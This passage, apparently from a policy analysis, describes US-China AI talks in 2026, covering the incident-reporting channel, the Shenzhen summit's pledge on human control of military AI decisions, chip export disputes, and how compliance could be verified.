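The two governments have a place to discuss these problems, though there is little public sign that they have begun. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements give the dialogue nearly the same purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, but the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions verification.

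The incident channel depends on each side's willingness to report its own problems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. Shortly before the November talks, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had noted in September that it was also unclear which incidents would count. A warning system can work without inspections because a state that sends a warning usually wants the other side to believe it. A limit on AI development is different because a state that breaks it has a strong incentive to hide the violation.

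Analysts did not expect rapid progress. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a way to compete, which made bold joint action very difficult. Other analysts thought modest steps were possible.

Officials then discussed making AI cooperation an outcome of the leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's objection does not necessarily rule out a two-country deal, but it makes an international inspectorate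 less likely while he is in office. The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". That phrase leaves open whether either side would inspect the other.

The best-documented result was the promise to keep humans involved in major military decisions, which resembles a 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent described the new promise in detail, but it doesn't explain how either country would check compliance. The mechanisms that researchers have designed for data centres would be of little help, because a chip might report which model it ran but not whether an officer had seriously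 considered the model's advice before giving an order.

The public record of the Shenzhen talks contains more about chips than verification, though officials may have discussed verification in private. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

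Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs high on the agenda. The AI dialogue could take up IFP's proposal without waiting for the two leaders to settle the chip dispute. Technical staff from both countries could start with a power meter or a fibre splitter that neither side considers secret, and list what each side would need to examine before allowing the device into a data centre.
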